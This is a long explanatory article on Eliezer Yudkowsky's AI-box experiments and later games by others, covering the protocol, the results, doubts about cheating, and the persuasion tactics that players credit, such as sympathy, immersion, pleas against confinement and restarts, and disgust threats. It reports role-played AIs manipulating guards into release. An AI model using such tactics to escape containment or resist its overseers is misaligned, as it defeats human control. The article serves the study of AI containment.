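# Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments and the debate over containing superintelligence

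## The proposal to box an AI, and the rules of the experiment

The AI-box experiment is a two-person conversation game that the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky devised in 2002. One player, the AI party, pretends to be an artificial intelligence far cleverer than any human, locked inside a computer with only a text channel to the outside. The other, the Gatekeeper, decides whether to release it. They type to each other for at least two hours, and if the Gatekeeper has not released the AI by the end, the AI party pays the Gatekeeper a sum agreed beforehand, called the handicap. Yudkowsky played the AI twice in 2002 and was released both times. He later played three more games, with mixed results, and the conversations remain secret.

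Yudkowsky was 22 at the time and already a full-time advocate for his view of AI. He had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines website. He arranged the first games on SL4, a mailing list that had opened in February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale of how startling an idea about future technology is. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by an early subscriber, describes SL4 as an offshoot of the older Extropians list and recalls long arguments there over whether a general AI would be safe by default or, as Yudkowsky maintained, dangerous.

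The Institute wanted to address that danger by designing AI to be benevolent, or "Friendly" in the list's vocabulary. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the features a mind would need for this. Many people Yudkowsky argued with thought there was an easier way.

### The box and the case against it

It is easier to build an AI first and worry about its character afterwards. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), the message that announced Yudkowsky's rules to the Extropians list on 6 July, has an imaginary speaker propose this. The speaker suggests keeping the AI in sealed hardware, with a single communications channel to the original programmers, and letting it out only once they are convinced that it is safe. Nobody would have to solve the problem of designing a benevolent mind in advance, because the programmers could question the finished one for as long as they liked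 and keep it confined if they disliked the answers.

Versions of the proposal had circulated for years. Atkins (1998), in *Re: Singularity: AI Morality*, imagined a corporation that builds a "slave" superintelligence to beat its rivals and keeps it in a secure room, with no link to the internet or any other computer and very strict procedures for the staff who deal with it. He thought this ought to hold it, barring wild discoveries in physics. Brian Atkins helped found the Singularity Institute less than two years later. Opponents of boxing had several replies, including that the software might have undiscovered flaws and that the AI might use physical tricks with the chips. The experiment takes up the reply that "humans are not secure", as Yudkowsky put it, and that a transhuman AI (the usual term in 2002 for what later writers mostly call a superintelligence) would simply talk someone into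 letting it out.

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had made a related argument nine years earlier in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993). He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who believed that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and safely examine what they produced. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and asked the reader to imagine being locked in at home, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that within a few years, by the prisoner's clock, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would also happen to set the prisoner free. At that ratio, a year for the prisoner takes about half a minute for the masters, so the escape plan could be ready within minutes of their time.

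Vinge's prisoner is only a fast human, a case he called "weak superhumanity". He thought a mind that was better in kind, not just faster, would differ from ours far more profoundly. He also considered building rules into the AI's mind instead of confining it, but rejected the idea because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly inferior to unrestricted ones, and economic competition would favour the dangerous models.

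The house analogy is weak evidence. Vinge gave no example of the helpful advice, and a prisoner with centuries to think still has to work from whatever data its masters let in. But the analogy does show a weakness in the scheme, which is that the prisoner can escape by means of the same advice its masters keep it for.

An AI with no means of communicating would be secure, but a contributor named Dan, in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, remarked on the Extropians list that such a machine is just "a giant space heater", and its owners might as well switch it off. A subscriber to SL4 added in June 2001 that a useful box must also let the AI leave eventually, since the plan is to release it once it has proved itself. To show where that leads, he told a story in which a boxed AI gives one visitor stock tips that make him a billionaire, repairs another's marriage, and hands a third, a pharmacologist,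 the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. It never asks to be let out. Soon the billionaire is offering five billion dollars for the AI to run a mutual fund, the pharmacologist wants to give it a laboratory, and there is a crowd on the lawn. Because some readers did not believe an AI could have uncanny power over human minds, the storyteller left that out and relied on ordinary gratitude and greed.

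### Two claims about persuasion

Yudkowsky had believed in something like the uncanny power for some time. In *Re: purpose of AIs*, Yudkowsky (1999) considered how he would fare guarding a "mild" transhuman with sixteen times the processing power of a human and four times the intelligence of the cleverest person on the list. It would run on an isolated computer that could output only to a text terminal. He thought there might be a fair fight if he started out absolutely determined to keep it in and watched his own mind for signs of tampering. If he went on talking to it and did not smash the machine with a sledgehammer, he expected to lose eventually. He gave himself no chance against anything much stronger.

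According to the same message, Yudkowsky thought in 1999 that releasing the AI was the correct decision, and that most people willing to reason with it would come to agree. So his early confidence rested partly on the AI having the better argument, rather than on an ability to persuade anyone of anything. Later accounts of the experiment tend to omit his view that the AI should be released.

By 2002 the disagreement had hardened into two claims. Supporters of boxing said they could not imagine anything that even a transhuman could say to make them let it out, and that they could always just say no. Yudkowsky claimed that a mind that thinks both faster and better than a human can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal.

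A game between two humans can undermine the boxer's claim. If someone sincerely says that no words could persuade them, and an ordinary person with a keyboard then persuades them, their failure to imagine such words was poor evidence that none existed. Yudkowsky's claim is much stronger. A win by the human playing the AI supports it only indirectly, since persuading one guard in one evening falls far short of taking over minds in general. A loss is hardly evidence against it, because the boxer can always be told that a transhuman would have done better. Yudkowsky was fairly clear that his target was the boxer's claim. When Michael Wiik called the experiments ridiculous and asked what they would prove, Yudkowsky (2002) answered in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that people kept saying they could not imagine being convinced against their will, and that the point was "to show that they are wrong".

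Others on the Extropians list doubted that the setting was worth testing. Hales (2002), in the same thread, argued that an AI that understood its jailer well enough to talk its way out would never have been in the box in the first place. He added that an AI raised in isolation would learn from isolation and deprivation, and so become one worth fearing. Yudkowsky mostly agreed with the first point, but expected advocates of boxing to fall back on a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, or on training an AI in the open and locking it up afterwards. All of these arrangements fail if the humans inside them cannot keep the AI in. That is a good reason to test the human link on its own, though such a test does not address Hales's worry about what the box would do to the AI.

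### The protocol

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down rules for anyone who wanted to try it. The protocol, which he keeps on his website, favors each side in some ways, though it can look lopsided at first.

The parties agree on a minimum time in advance, normally two hours. The Gatekeeper must spend that time in real conversation and may not, for instance, turn away from the screen and listen to music until it is over. The Gatekeeper also can't end the game early by announcing that he has destroyed the hardware. Until the minimum is up, the AI party can lose only by conceding. The minimum binds only the Gatekeeper. Yudkowsky explained on the list that the AI party can continue for as long as the Gatekeeper is willing to listen, and his second game lasted about four hours.

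The AI is released only if the Gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily decides to let it out. Tricking him into typing the words in answer to some other question does not count. Neither does a mistake that would plainly free a real AI, such as accepting the blueprint for an advanced manufacturing device or opening a supposedly harmless internet connection. This makes the AI party's job much harder than a real AI's, which could also escape through such tricks and mistakes.

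Within the fiction, the AI may promise or threaten anything. The person playing it may not make real-world threats or offer the other player real rewards, such as payment after the game or a favour through a third party. The only material stake is the handicap, a small sum the Gatekeeper receives for refusing to release the AI, so the Gatekeeper has no financial reason to agree.

The Gatekeeper needs no reason to keep the AI in the box. He may resist with logic, bad logic or flat refusal, or drop out of character and point out that this is a game and he would like his ten dollars. No rule obliges him to give way to a good argument, although many people who hear about the experiment assume that one does.

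The AI party decides the result of any test that the Gatekeeper runs on the AI or its products. Without this rule, a Gatekeeper could end every discussion by reporting that he had inspected the source code and found it malevolent. But the rule also deprives him of evidence that the AI does not control, which is the main thing a real guard would rely on. This rule departs furthest from the original proposal, in which the programmers confine the AI so that they can examine it.

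A cancer cure shows how these rules work together. Suppose the Gatekeeper says he will not release the AI unless it first cures cancer. The AI party cannot produce a real cure, and the demand would otherwise end the conversation, so the AI party may simply say that it has produced one, and both players must then treat the cure as real. The Gatekeeper may ask for clinical trials, but if the AI party replies that the trials went perfectly, he cannot declare that the patients died. The AI has then met the condition in full, but the Gatekeeper may still refuse to release it. He may object, sensibly, that a hostile AI would also cure cancer to get out, or he may say that he has changed his mind. Meeting the condition gives the AI party a talking point and may embarrass the Gatekeeper, but it does not oblige him to release the AI.

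There is also only one Gatekeeper, and he alone can decide to open the box. He cannot say that he needs a committee's approval, and no colleague reads the conversation alongside him. A real laboratory could easily add both safeguards, so this part of the set-up favours the AI. Anders Sandberg, another regular on the Extropians list, suggested running the scenario as a role-playing game with a committee of guards. Yudkowsky was interested but asked that anyone who did so report it as role-playing. He said that a role-playing game should give both sides a fair chance, whereas finding that the AI had no fair chance would have been a perfectly good result for the experiment. In the same thread, Sandberg (2002) denied that good role-playing needs winners and losers, and sketched a variant in which the AI can only exchange information. The AI might give the humans a program and recommend running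 it, but they could first spend years looking for a back door. This variant is closer to what advocates of boxing had proposed than the experiment's protocol is.

Wiik also complained that the person playing the AI could lie, even when promising to follow the rules. Yudkowsky answered that the Gatekeeper decides what violates the protocol and is the one who sends the email announcing that he let the AI out. If he thinks the AI player cheated, he does not send it.

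Hal Finney (2002), also in that thread, found the experiments fascinating but wondered how committed the Gatekeepers had really been. They said they were firm, but he asked what they imagined would happen if they gave in, and why they wanted to keep the AI in the box at all. He proposed that outsiders question each Gatekeeper in public beforehand and offer him reasons to hold out, so that everyone could see how strong a conviction the AI party had to overcome. Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point and promised to suggest it the next time. He could have agreed to it easily, since a public interview before the game reveals nothing that happens during it.

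### The secrecy rule

The players may announce only the outcome of the game. When a reader of the Extropians list asked on 9 July 2002 whether the conversations were still secret, Yudkowsky said that they were and that this was "part of the point". He did not want people to read a transcript and conclude that they would not have been convinced. He reasoned that if boxers did not know what had happened to the Gatekeeper, they would find it harder to persuade themselves that it could not happen to them. He added, seemingly at least half in jest, that he did not want anyone else to know "the human root password", a reference to the password that gives full control of a computer.

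The main reason for the secrecy rule is that an argument that works on one guard may depend on that guard's particular beliefs and weaknesses, so a reader who isn't persuaded by it learns very little about what would persuade him. But the rule also stops outsiders from checking what the winning player did, and critics have objected to it ever since.

Before the two games that made the experiment famous, Yudkowsky and his opponents agreed only on secrecy and a two-hour minimum. He wrote the rest of the protocol afterwards, based on his experience of playing. He called the results anecdotal evidence.

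## Yudkowsky's five games and whether the results can be trusted

Yudkowsky played the first game in March 2002 against Nathan Russell, with a handicap of $10 and an agreed minimum of two hours. Russell released him, although Yudkowsky later said that Russell had found it hard to imagine any words that could make him go against something he had firmly resolved in advance to believe.

The second Gatekeeper was David McFadzean, a better-known figure in the same circles, who thought Russell's loss proved nothing and was still convinced that Yudkowsky could not persuade him to let the AI out. Yudkowsky asked whether a transhuman AI could. After some serious thought, McFadzean said he couldn't imagine anything even a transhuman might say that would persuade him. They played for $20 in July 2002. McFadzean could have stopped after two hours and collected the money, but he continued for about two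 more and then released the AI.

Both games left a public record at the time. When Yudkowsky announced them, he linked to four SL4 messages about the first game and three about the second. The results baffled people as word spread. On Something Awful, a comedy forum, one poster called Yudkowsky "the scariest person the internet has ever introduced me to". Another said that a Gatekeeper could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other websites. The protocol allows the repeated "No" but forbids reading other websites.

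### Three games for thousands of dollars

People then began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars to try it on them. In a 2008 essay about attempting things that look impossible, he gave the example of someone promising him $5,000 if he could talk his way out. This reversed the handicap, because the Gatekeeper would now owe Yudkowsky money for giving in.

Yudkowsky also relaxed his own policy, stated on his protocol page, of playing only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine how even a transhuman AI would persuade them. The new challengers didn't seem to believe they were impossible to persuade, and struck him as merely curious. But the money tempted him, so he checked that they could afford to lose it and played three more games. He won the first, lost the next two and gave up.

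The essay does not name the three Gatekeepers. Their names come from *Discussion*, a thread on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, where users argued over his achievements in his field. According to one comment, Carl Shulman released the AI, while Russell Wallace and D. Alex did not. The commenter suspects that Wallace and D. Alex cared more about the money "than me", so the commenter must be Shulman. He thought the stakes had been more than a hundred times those of the first two games.

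Wallace confirmed his result in the comments on the 2008 essay and described the game as far as the secrecy rule allowed. He took the question of whether to release the AI seriously throughout but never came close to agreeing. He was so absorbed in the scene that he didn't think about the money, and he joked that in an earthquake he would probably have worked it into the story before leaving the keyboard.

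Yudkowsky had made what he called a desperate effort, and losing wrecked him for that day and the next. He also disliked the person he became when he started to lose. In the comments he gave another reason for stopping. A reader had argued that he couldn't have any general power over people's minds, because if he did, the Singularity Institute would never have to worry about finding donors. Yudkowsky was aghast that so many readers assumed he had no ethics. He had suspected that he had an ability he could never test in real life, and the game let him find out whether he was really giving something up for his principles or overestimating himself. But going all-out against another person meant practising skills he didn't think he should practise. He announced that he was out of the game unless Google co-founder Larry Page wanted to try it for a million dollars or so.

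Yudkowsky never got around to adding the last three games to his website. The protocol page still lists only the two wins, so anyone who reads only that page would think he had won every game. One reader who knew only about the wins was halfway through the 2008 essay, and ready to bet $2,000 against Yudkowsky's $100, before reaching the paragraphs about the losses.

### How much five games can show

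Three of the five Gatekeepers released the AI. A contributor to *Discussion* argued that even a sample this small is statistically significant, and the arithmetic supports this. If Gatekeepers give way only 1% of the time, the chance of three or more releases in five games is about 1 in 100,000 (10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² for exactly three, plus the tiny chances of four and five). Even if they give way 10% of the time, the chance is below 1 in 100. So if the reports are true, it is very hard to maintain that a resolute person will almost never yield to another human at a keyboard, at least for the kind of people who played Yudkowsky.

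Three releases in five games give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for the true release rate. This calculation also treats the games as independent draws from a single population, but Yudkowsky played the AI every time and chose his opponents by different standards in 2002 than in later games.

A second apparent pattern in the record, that Yudkowsky wins when little money is at stake and loses when more is, could be due to chance. He won both of the low-stakes games and one of the three high-stakes games. Three wins can be distributed over five games in ten ways, and in three of those he wins both low-stakes games, so chance alone would produce a split this lopsided 3 times in 10.

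Shulman's account makes the pattern look stronger. He said he went into his game intending not to care about the stakes, because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. If his game is therefore grouped with the low-stakes games, Yudkowsky won all three games in which the money did not matter and lost the other two. That split would occur by chance only 1 time in 10. But Shulman grouped the games this way after he knew the results, and Wallace denied that he had been thinking about the money.

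### Why he lost twice

Shulman was still confident about the cause of the losses. He told Yudkowsky that he couldn't win against anyone with a real motive to hold out, whether money or status, and that beating Shulman had made him overconfident enough to accept the two challenges he lost. Yudkowsky had described a harsher version of the game, in which the Gatekeeper plans to destroy the AI immediately and the AI party can send only one sentence first. He thought he would have a decent chance of winning it against a sincere believer in boxing if the stakes were huge enough. Shulman disagreed. He was also willing to bet against Yudkowsky in ordinary high-stakes games, except where the Gatekeeper had put the money in escrow beforehand, presumably because money already handed over is easier to ignore.

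Money may also have changed who played. Someone who stakes $5,000 on his own resolve is probably more resolute than someone who accepts a game in which he can only gain $10. In that case, the later Gatekeepers would have been harder to persuade even if they forgot about the money once the game began.

Two of the games fit badly with another possible explanation, suggested by Yudkowsky's remark that the later challengers were merely curious, that the AI party does best against people who have a firm conviction to overturn. Shulman was curious by his own account, and he released the AI. Wallace won, and wrote afterwards that he believed no possible entity could persuade him to do arbitrary things over a chat line if it had only ordinary sources of information about him. He was unsure whether this would hold if the AI had a copy of his mind and enormous computing power to experiment on it. His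 belief is close to the boxers' claim, though winning may have made him surer of it.

People also disagree about which games were more realistic. A real guard would have far more at stake than a few thousand dollars, and one contributor to *Discussion* concluded from the record that people become mostly immune to Yudkowsky once they feel a bit of real fear. But a $5,000 stake only gives a player a reason to refuse, even if he believes releasing the AI is best for the world, whereas a guard inside the story who came to believe that would have a reason to release it. Shulman accepted that a real guard would have strong reasons to keep the AI in, and added that the incentives to let it out would also be real.

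### Could the players have faked it?

All of this assumes that the games went as the players reported. Ron Garret, a reader who greatly admired Yudkowsky's writing, objected in the comments on the 2008 essay that keeping experimental data secret is anathema to science, and that the only evidence of a win was the Gatekeeper's own statement. He said that if he played the AI, he would send the Gatekeeper $500 through PayPal and promise another $500 for announcing a release. He thought something like this was overwhelmingly more probable than a genuine win. A contributor to *Discussion* called the experiment junk science, an unrecorded role-playing game with no witnesses. The contributor said people should learn about as much from it as from a television show by the British mentalist Derren Brown, whose viewers can't easily tell whether his volunteers are in on the trick.

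The low odds that make the results impressive also make a hoax look more likely. Suppose someone is certain that honest Gatekeepers yield 1% of the time and puts the chance of a hoax at 1 in 1,000. Three releases in five would be a 1 in 100,000 event in honest games but unsurprising in staged ones, so this person should conclude that a hoax is about a hundred times likelier than honest play. But nobody is entitled to be that certain about the 1%. If the same person had allowed a 1 in 20 chance that people are much more persuadable and yield half the time, that explanation would be about 25 times likelier than a hoax. These numbers are invented, but anyone who concludes from the results alone that the players cheated has to be nearly as sure as the boxers were that persuasion cannot work.

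A hoax is also a poor explanation of Yudkowsky's losses. When Garret asked how anyone could know that Wallace was not a persona created by Yudkowsky, Wallace replied that he hadn't let the AI out. If Yudkowsky were inventing Gatekeepers to show off his abilities, he would have little reason to invent two who beat him, unless he wanted his record to look less suspicious. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky would have had to make Russell and McFadzean believable as people and maintain their identities long enough to avoid suspicion.

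Bribery of a real Gatekeeper is harder to rule out. The protocol recommends that the players announce a game and its handicap in advance, and that the Gatekeeper, if he has a digital signature, use it to sign a message confirming a release. One defender in *Discussion* thought that advance publication made the results materially better than ordinary anecdotes. Announcing a game does make a loss harder to hide, and a signature makes the Gatekeeper harder to impersonate, but neither prevents a private payment.

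Yudkowsky wrote in the 2008 essay that he had not bribed the other player or otherwise violated the spirit of the experiment. When users of Hacker News, a link-sharing site, pressed him to explain how he had won, he gave one hint, saying there was no "super-clever special trick" and "I just did it the hard way." He dismissed two popular guesses, that he had threatened to destroy the world once he got out or had offered the Gatekeeper a trillion dollars, because a Gatekeeper would just keep saying no.

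The essay describes his attitude more than his method. He thinks the AI party should remember that the Gatekeeper can always refuse, but still aim to win rather than just make a good attempt. Almost any tactic fits this attitude, so the essay hardly helps an outsider decide whether the win was fair.

Wallace said that there had been no cheap tricks and that he and Yudkowsky had followed the spirit as well as the letter of the protocol. But Wallace was the Gatekeeper in a game that Yudkowsky lost, so he could not vouch for the three games that ended in release.

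### The publicity argument

Silas Barta, another reader of the essay, suggested how Yudkowsky could have won without a bribe. Barta had at first thought the game unwinnable, because the Gatekeeper would have to knowingly give up money and look gullible. He then thought that Yudkowsky might have persuaded the Gatekeeper that a win for the AI would get people interested in the dangers of AI, and that this would be a good thing. The Gatekeeper would then release the AI voluntarily. A contributor to *Discussion*, who had confidently predicted before the first games that nobody would let Yudkowsky out, suspected the same thing. The contributor knew that Yudkowsky had denied using such a trick, but noted that he would deny it whether or not he had used it.

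Readers disagreed about whether it would be cheating. The relevant rule seems to forbid it, since the AI party may not offer "any real-world considerations", but the examples that follow are all payments or threats. Barta argued that the experiment was meant to test whether a clever enough opponent could find an argument the Gatekeeper had not anticipated. He also complained that Wallace's assurance was worth little unless people knew what Wallace would count as a cheap trick. The rule was written too late to apply to the first two games, although Yudkowsky says he followed it voluntarily in both.

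This argument probably did not win the first two games. It appeals to someone who already thinks boxing is unsafe and would like the public to agree. By Yudkowsky's account, Russell and McFadzean played because they believed they could keep the AI in, and it would be odd for them to lose on purpose to spread the opposite view. The argument is more likely to have worked on Shulman. One participant in *Discussion* who had no connection with the Singularity Institute remarked that an outsider's defeat would count for more than Shulman's.

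If the publicity argument did work on a gatekeeper, his decision to let the AI out would still refute his claim that no words could persuade him. But it would have no bearing on a real AI, which could hardly get out by arguing that its escape would be good publicity for AI safety.

### Ways to check a game

One contributor to *Discussion* repeated Yudkowsky's reason for keeping the transcripts secret. Another replied that Yudkowsky's case would be even stronger if he published them and people kept letting him out.

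Garret himself came to see some use in secrecy. While preparing to play the AI in a game of his own, which he lost, he assumed that success required secrecy, and this led him to an approach he thought had a good chance. He refused to describe it because, he said, explaining it would spoil it, and anyone who heard it could then correctly answer that it would never work.

The secrecy rule allows exceptions if both players consent, so they could show the log to someone whom both sides of the dispute trust without making it public. That person could report whether the AI party had offered money or appealed to publicity, without revealing what changed the Gatekeeper's mind. But they would not see a payment that the players had arranged elsewhere, and might not recognise a conversation that the players had scripted together. Yudkowsky suggested a judge for a different purpose in 2002, in a variant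 where the judge follows the chat and decides whether the AI has tricked the Gatekeeper into accepting a Trojan horse.

In July 2002, Finney proposed questioning the Gatekeeper publicly before the game, and Yudkowsky added the idea to the protocol page as a reader's recommendation. Public questioning would not expose a bribe either, but it would help outsiders tell whether the Gatekeeper was committed to boxing AI or merely curious. It would also give the Gatekeeper a reputation to protect. If Shulman is right that status can strengthen a Gatekeeper's resolve as much as money can, this would make the game considerably harder for the AI party to win.

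## Games played by others

Other people took up the game almost as soon as Yudkowsky had written down his protocol, and by the end of July 2002 someone else's series of games had appeared on SL4. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread Byzantine Laser started on the forum of the role-playing game Eclipse Phase, a participant called Arenamontanus thought this series strengthened the case that even a human-level AI would be hard to keep locked up, because Yudkowsky is hard to beat in an argument and now a second person had succeeded. Arenamontanus still wanted someone to run the experiment properly and publish it, so that academics could cite it as more than an anecdote.

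A LessWrong user later recalled a series of games that another user thought was the same series. As the first user remembered it, the player tried several kinds of AI, some completely honest and some perhaps duller than a human, and the hostile ones got out faster on average. Only one Gatekeeper refused to let the AI out, a fundamentalist Christian who considered AI research immoral and would not discuss the matter past a certain point. The first user called this memory "extremely fallible".

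In a better-documented early game, described in *ai box role plays*, lessdazed played the AI against Normal_Anomaly for 50 points of karma, the score that LessWrong users earn from each other's votes. The AI stayed in the box, but Normal_Anomaly's decision had come to depend on parts of the story that nobody had settled, so the players halved the wager. Normal_Anomaly recommended agreeing beforehand on how the AI was built and how likely it is to be friendly. Normal_Anomaly's confidence that no human could persuade them to release the AI rose from over 80% before the game to 85% afterwards, while their confidence that a transhuman could not fell from over 30% to below 10%.

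### Tuxedage's games

The longest documented series by a single player after Yudkowsky's began in January 2013, when the player lost as the AI. The gatekeeper had treated the game as a battle of wits for bragging rights, and was surprised when the AI player attacked him through a weakness he knew he had but had never thought relevant. He found the evening emotionally wrecking and did not expect to play again soon. The AI player decided that winning must be much easier than people assumed, and set out to prove it.

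Tuxedage reported the results that September in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. He won the first game as the Gatekeeper by persuading the AI party, Fjoelsvider, to stay in the box, which counts as conceding. In the second, he played the AI and SoundLogic released him. SoundLogic had offered him $20 to play and $40 more if he won. A reader checked the log and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. SoundLogic reported being unsure for quite a while whether the release had been the right decision, before concluding that it had not been.

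By then Tuxedage had written his own ruleset, which forbids the Gatekeeper from answering every message with "k", checking Facebook or chatting with other people during the game. He believed Yudkowsky's rules allowed all of this, although they already require real conversation. He expected his changes to help the AI party slightly, while SoundLogic thought they had made no difference. One reader objected to making things easier for the AI, arguing that a real laboratory would make things harder.

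After the win, many people challenged Tuxedage, and he chose two who would pay $300 for a game and $750 if he won, with the winnings going to MIRI. He lost to both. The first, Alexei, had complained that it isn't hard to say no, and put Tuxedage's chance of winning at 2%, while Tuxedage put it at 90%.

As he prepared, Alexei worried that he might be compelled to release the AI if the AI party could declare, as part of the backstory, that its builders had taken extraordinary care over safety. So the players changed the rules to let the Gatekeeper, instead of the AI party, settle facts about the imagined world. If the AI claimed that people were dying because it was locked up, Alexei could reply that in this world nobody was dying.

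Alexei held out for two and a half hours and about 13,000 words. He nearly lost a couple of times, and was convinced he would have lost under the usual rules. Tuxedage refused to blame the rule change for his loss. He had misread Alexei's personality despite knowing him, and couldn't keep him talking after the time was up because Alexei had to leave immediately.

The second challenger, who stayed anonymous, played for five hours and about 17,000 words under the unaltered Tuxedage ruleset. He gave Tuxedage less than a 1% chance of winning, while Tuxedage put his own chances at 85%. The challenger had studied Tuxedage's earlier reports, knew that he relied on prepared scripts, and deceived Tuxedage for half the game. He recognised Tuxedage's main tactic just in time, and thought he might well have given in if Tuxedage had published less about his methods. His experience supports publishing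 transcripts, because a guard facing a real AI would also benefit from knowing what had worked on others. Alexei read the log of this game and vouched for it.

Tuxedage later announced a win against another anonymous Gatekeeper and a total record of three wins and three losses. As the AI, he won two of five games if that total includes his win as Gatekeeper, or three of six if it doesn't. Either record is close to Yudkowsky's three wins in five games. After his two losses, Tuxedage wondered whether he was skilled but unlucky, or whether he had won by luck and his opponents praised him because they had paid to play. Alexei said the $300 was well spent, though having paid it may have influenced his opinion.

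### A win with a published log

Tuxedage kept his winning logs private, but pinkgothic (2015) published one, with the Gatekeeper's consent, in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*. A keen text role-player, pinkgothic did not feel part of the LessWrong community and expected to lose. The Gatekeeper, Tarwedge, was a regular role-playing partner who intended to keep the AI in the box by any means and put pinkgothic's chance of winning at 0%. They played over a text chat service in the spring of 2015, and pinkgothic sat in a closet to get into the part. The game used the Tuxedage ruleset, with no money at stake and a time limit of two and a half hours.

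Tarwedge led the conversation for most of the first two hours. He played an examiner testing a prototype, asked questions about ethics and deflected the questions he got back. Eventually pinkgothic steered him to confinement, arguing that isolating a thinking being is cruel and would in time ruin its ability to think. The operators could avoid that problem by restarting the AI from a backup. But pinkgothic's character realised with horror that they might already have done so, and that it would have no memory of its earlier imprisonments. It asked Tarwedge to assure it that this was the first time.

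Tarwedge asked a few more questions and then released the AI, after two hours and 32 minutes. Pinkgothic later understood him to mean that he had either run out of reasons to refuse or lost track of them in his confusion. Tarwedge raised his estimate of a real AI's chance of beating him from 25% to 90%, and gave pinkgothic a 75% chance against an average person.

Tarwedge forgot to look at the clock, so the release came two minutes after the time at which pinkgothic had said the AI would lose. It would still count under Yudkowsky's protocol, which sets only a minimum time. pinkgothic also forgot to save the conversation, and a computer restart left a gap in Tarwedge's copy that the two players filled in from memory. The restart was due a little over half an hour before the release, so the gap may include part of the exchange that decided the game.

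Alexandra Surdina, a colleague of pinkgothic's and a member of the LessWrong community, reviewed the session and accepted it as a win. Her one reservation was about the backstory. The players had agreed at the start that the Gatekeeper ran the project and that his staff were competent and trusted his judgement. This suggests that the staff probably built the AI as intended, which gives the Gatekeeper a reason to trust it. She doubted that this decided the outcome, but she and pinkgothic both wanted the rules to require a neutral setting. Alexei had demanded control of the story to avoid this kind of advantage.

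After reading the log, a reader called lmm accepted the game as genuine, which lmm had not done for any of the secret ones. But lmm still did not believe the result and admitted to being confused, without faulting any particular step. lmm probably found the words too weak to have moved anyone. pinkgothic had warned that the log conveys little of the tension, and a reader has not spent two hours playing opposite a friend who seems to be in distress.

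Other readers reacted much as Yudkowsky had predicted they would if he released his transcripts. One said he would never have done what Tarwedge did if he were worried that the AI was unfriendly, but he still thought the log showed very convincingly that someone would release a boxed AI once people accepted that it was sentient and it did not seem obviously evil. Another reader thought an AI was unlikely to be sentient unless its makers had designed it to be, and that a sentient one was far more likely to be hostile, so pinkgothic's appeal would presumably have made him more suspicious. People at a LessWrong gathering in Berlin remarked that the appeal would not sway a pure consequentialist, someone who judges actions only by their results. pinkgothic agreed, but thought that few people reason that way in practice.

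### Later games

Datawitch reported a more surprising defeat in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Datawitch lives with the AI party, Ra, so they went to separate rooms and typed on Discord, a chat service. They played without a handicap because $20 meant nothing to Datawitch, a well-paid software engineer, and a sum large enough to matter would have been hard on Ra. They did not announce the game on LessWrong in advance, though Datawitch told a few friends.

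Datawitch knew the rules well and planned to drop out of character or admit that the AI was right, and still refuse to release it. The plan looked unbeatable, but Datawitch gave in after about four hours, twice the required time. Datawitch expected to lose a rematch faster, and thought that the weakness Ra exploited was at least common and perhaps universal. The players kept the log secret, partly because Datawitch had said personal things and would have spoken differently without expecting privacy. The game had no stake, no advance announcement and no outside reader of the log, so the result rests on the players' honesty. Datawitch's account is still useful because it describes someone who lost the desire to use a sound strategy that was available throughout the game.

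DaemonicSigil won as Gatekeeper against an AI party who relied on disgust. The AI party falsely claimed to have written a program that would send the most revolting text on the internet, line by line, until the Gatekeeper gave up. DaemonicSigil acknowledged the warning, and the AI party, who had nothing else prepared, played on for a while and then conceded. DaemonicSigil estimated that the threat would have worked on 15% of LessWrong users and 20% of the general public. A win for the AI party would have shown little about AI, because the rules oblige the Gatekeeper to keep reading, whereas a real guard could look away and have the machine shut down. The AI party accepted this criticism and said their only aim had been to win.

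In another game, an anonymous Gatekeeper held out for two hours and 20 minutes by acting like a bureaucrat. He told the AI party that the law forbade a proposed test, or that he had to check with a colleague, and came back with another question. Everything took about three times as long as it should have. The AI party ran out of time, but by then the Gatekeeper had granted access to the records of 500 hospitals and allowed the release of nanobots the AI had designed. Under the protocol, the Gatekeeper won because he never knowingly let the AI out, though the same concessions could have been catastrophic in reality.

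### What the players think worked

Sympathy comes up most often. It is the basis of pinkgothic's whole argument, and Tuxedage suspected that good novelists would do well as the AI because they can make a reader care about a character. He warned Gatekeepers that they would lose if they felt any empathy for the AI or the person playing it.

Sympathy seems to require immersion in the story. Tarwedge had thrown himself into the part of the examiner, and pinkgothic thought this made it hard for him to step out of it. Tuxedage said the method he had saved for last against SoundLogic depended on making the Gatekeeper lose his sense of reality, and so needed a long build-up. Tuxedage botched it, but SoundLogic said it would have worked if done properly. The anonymous Gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage had planned to talk only about things he did not take seriously, and was in danger of losing only after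 Tuxedage made him care about the discussion.

The evidence is mixed on how much it helps to know the Gatekeeper. Ra knew Datawitch very well and won. Tuxedage advised against playing friends because they are easier to beat and the game can damage the friendship. He later lost to Alexei, whom he knew, and concluded that familiarity had also helped Alexei anticipate him. pinkgothic prepared some personal material about Tarwedge but never used it, and thought it would have backfired.

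All of this is the players' own interpretation, and for most of the games nobody else can check it against a log. A sceptic commenting on Tuxedage's report suggested instead that LessWrong users are unusually easy to beat, because they have taught themselves to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. An AI party can give them a few carefully chosen outcomes that all favour release, and they will do the sum without noticing how much it leaves out. In the sceptic's view, a reasonable person without this training would ignore the argument. Someone replied that such a person might instead be persuaded that it is unchristian or illiberal to imprison an innocent being. Nobody has tested either guess, since nearly all the known Gatekeepers came from the same small community.

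### Why there is no success rate

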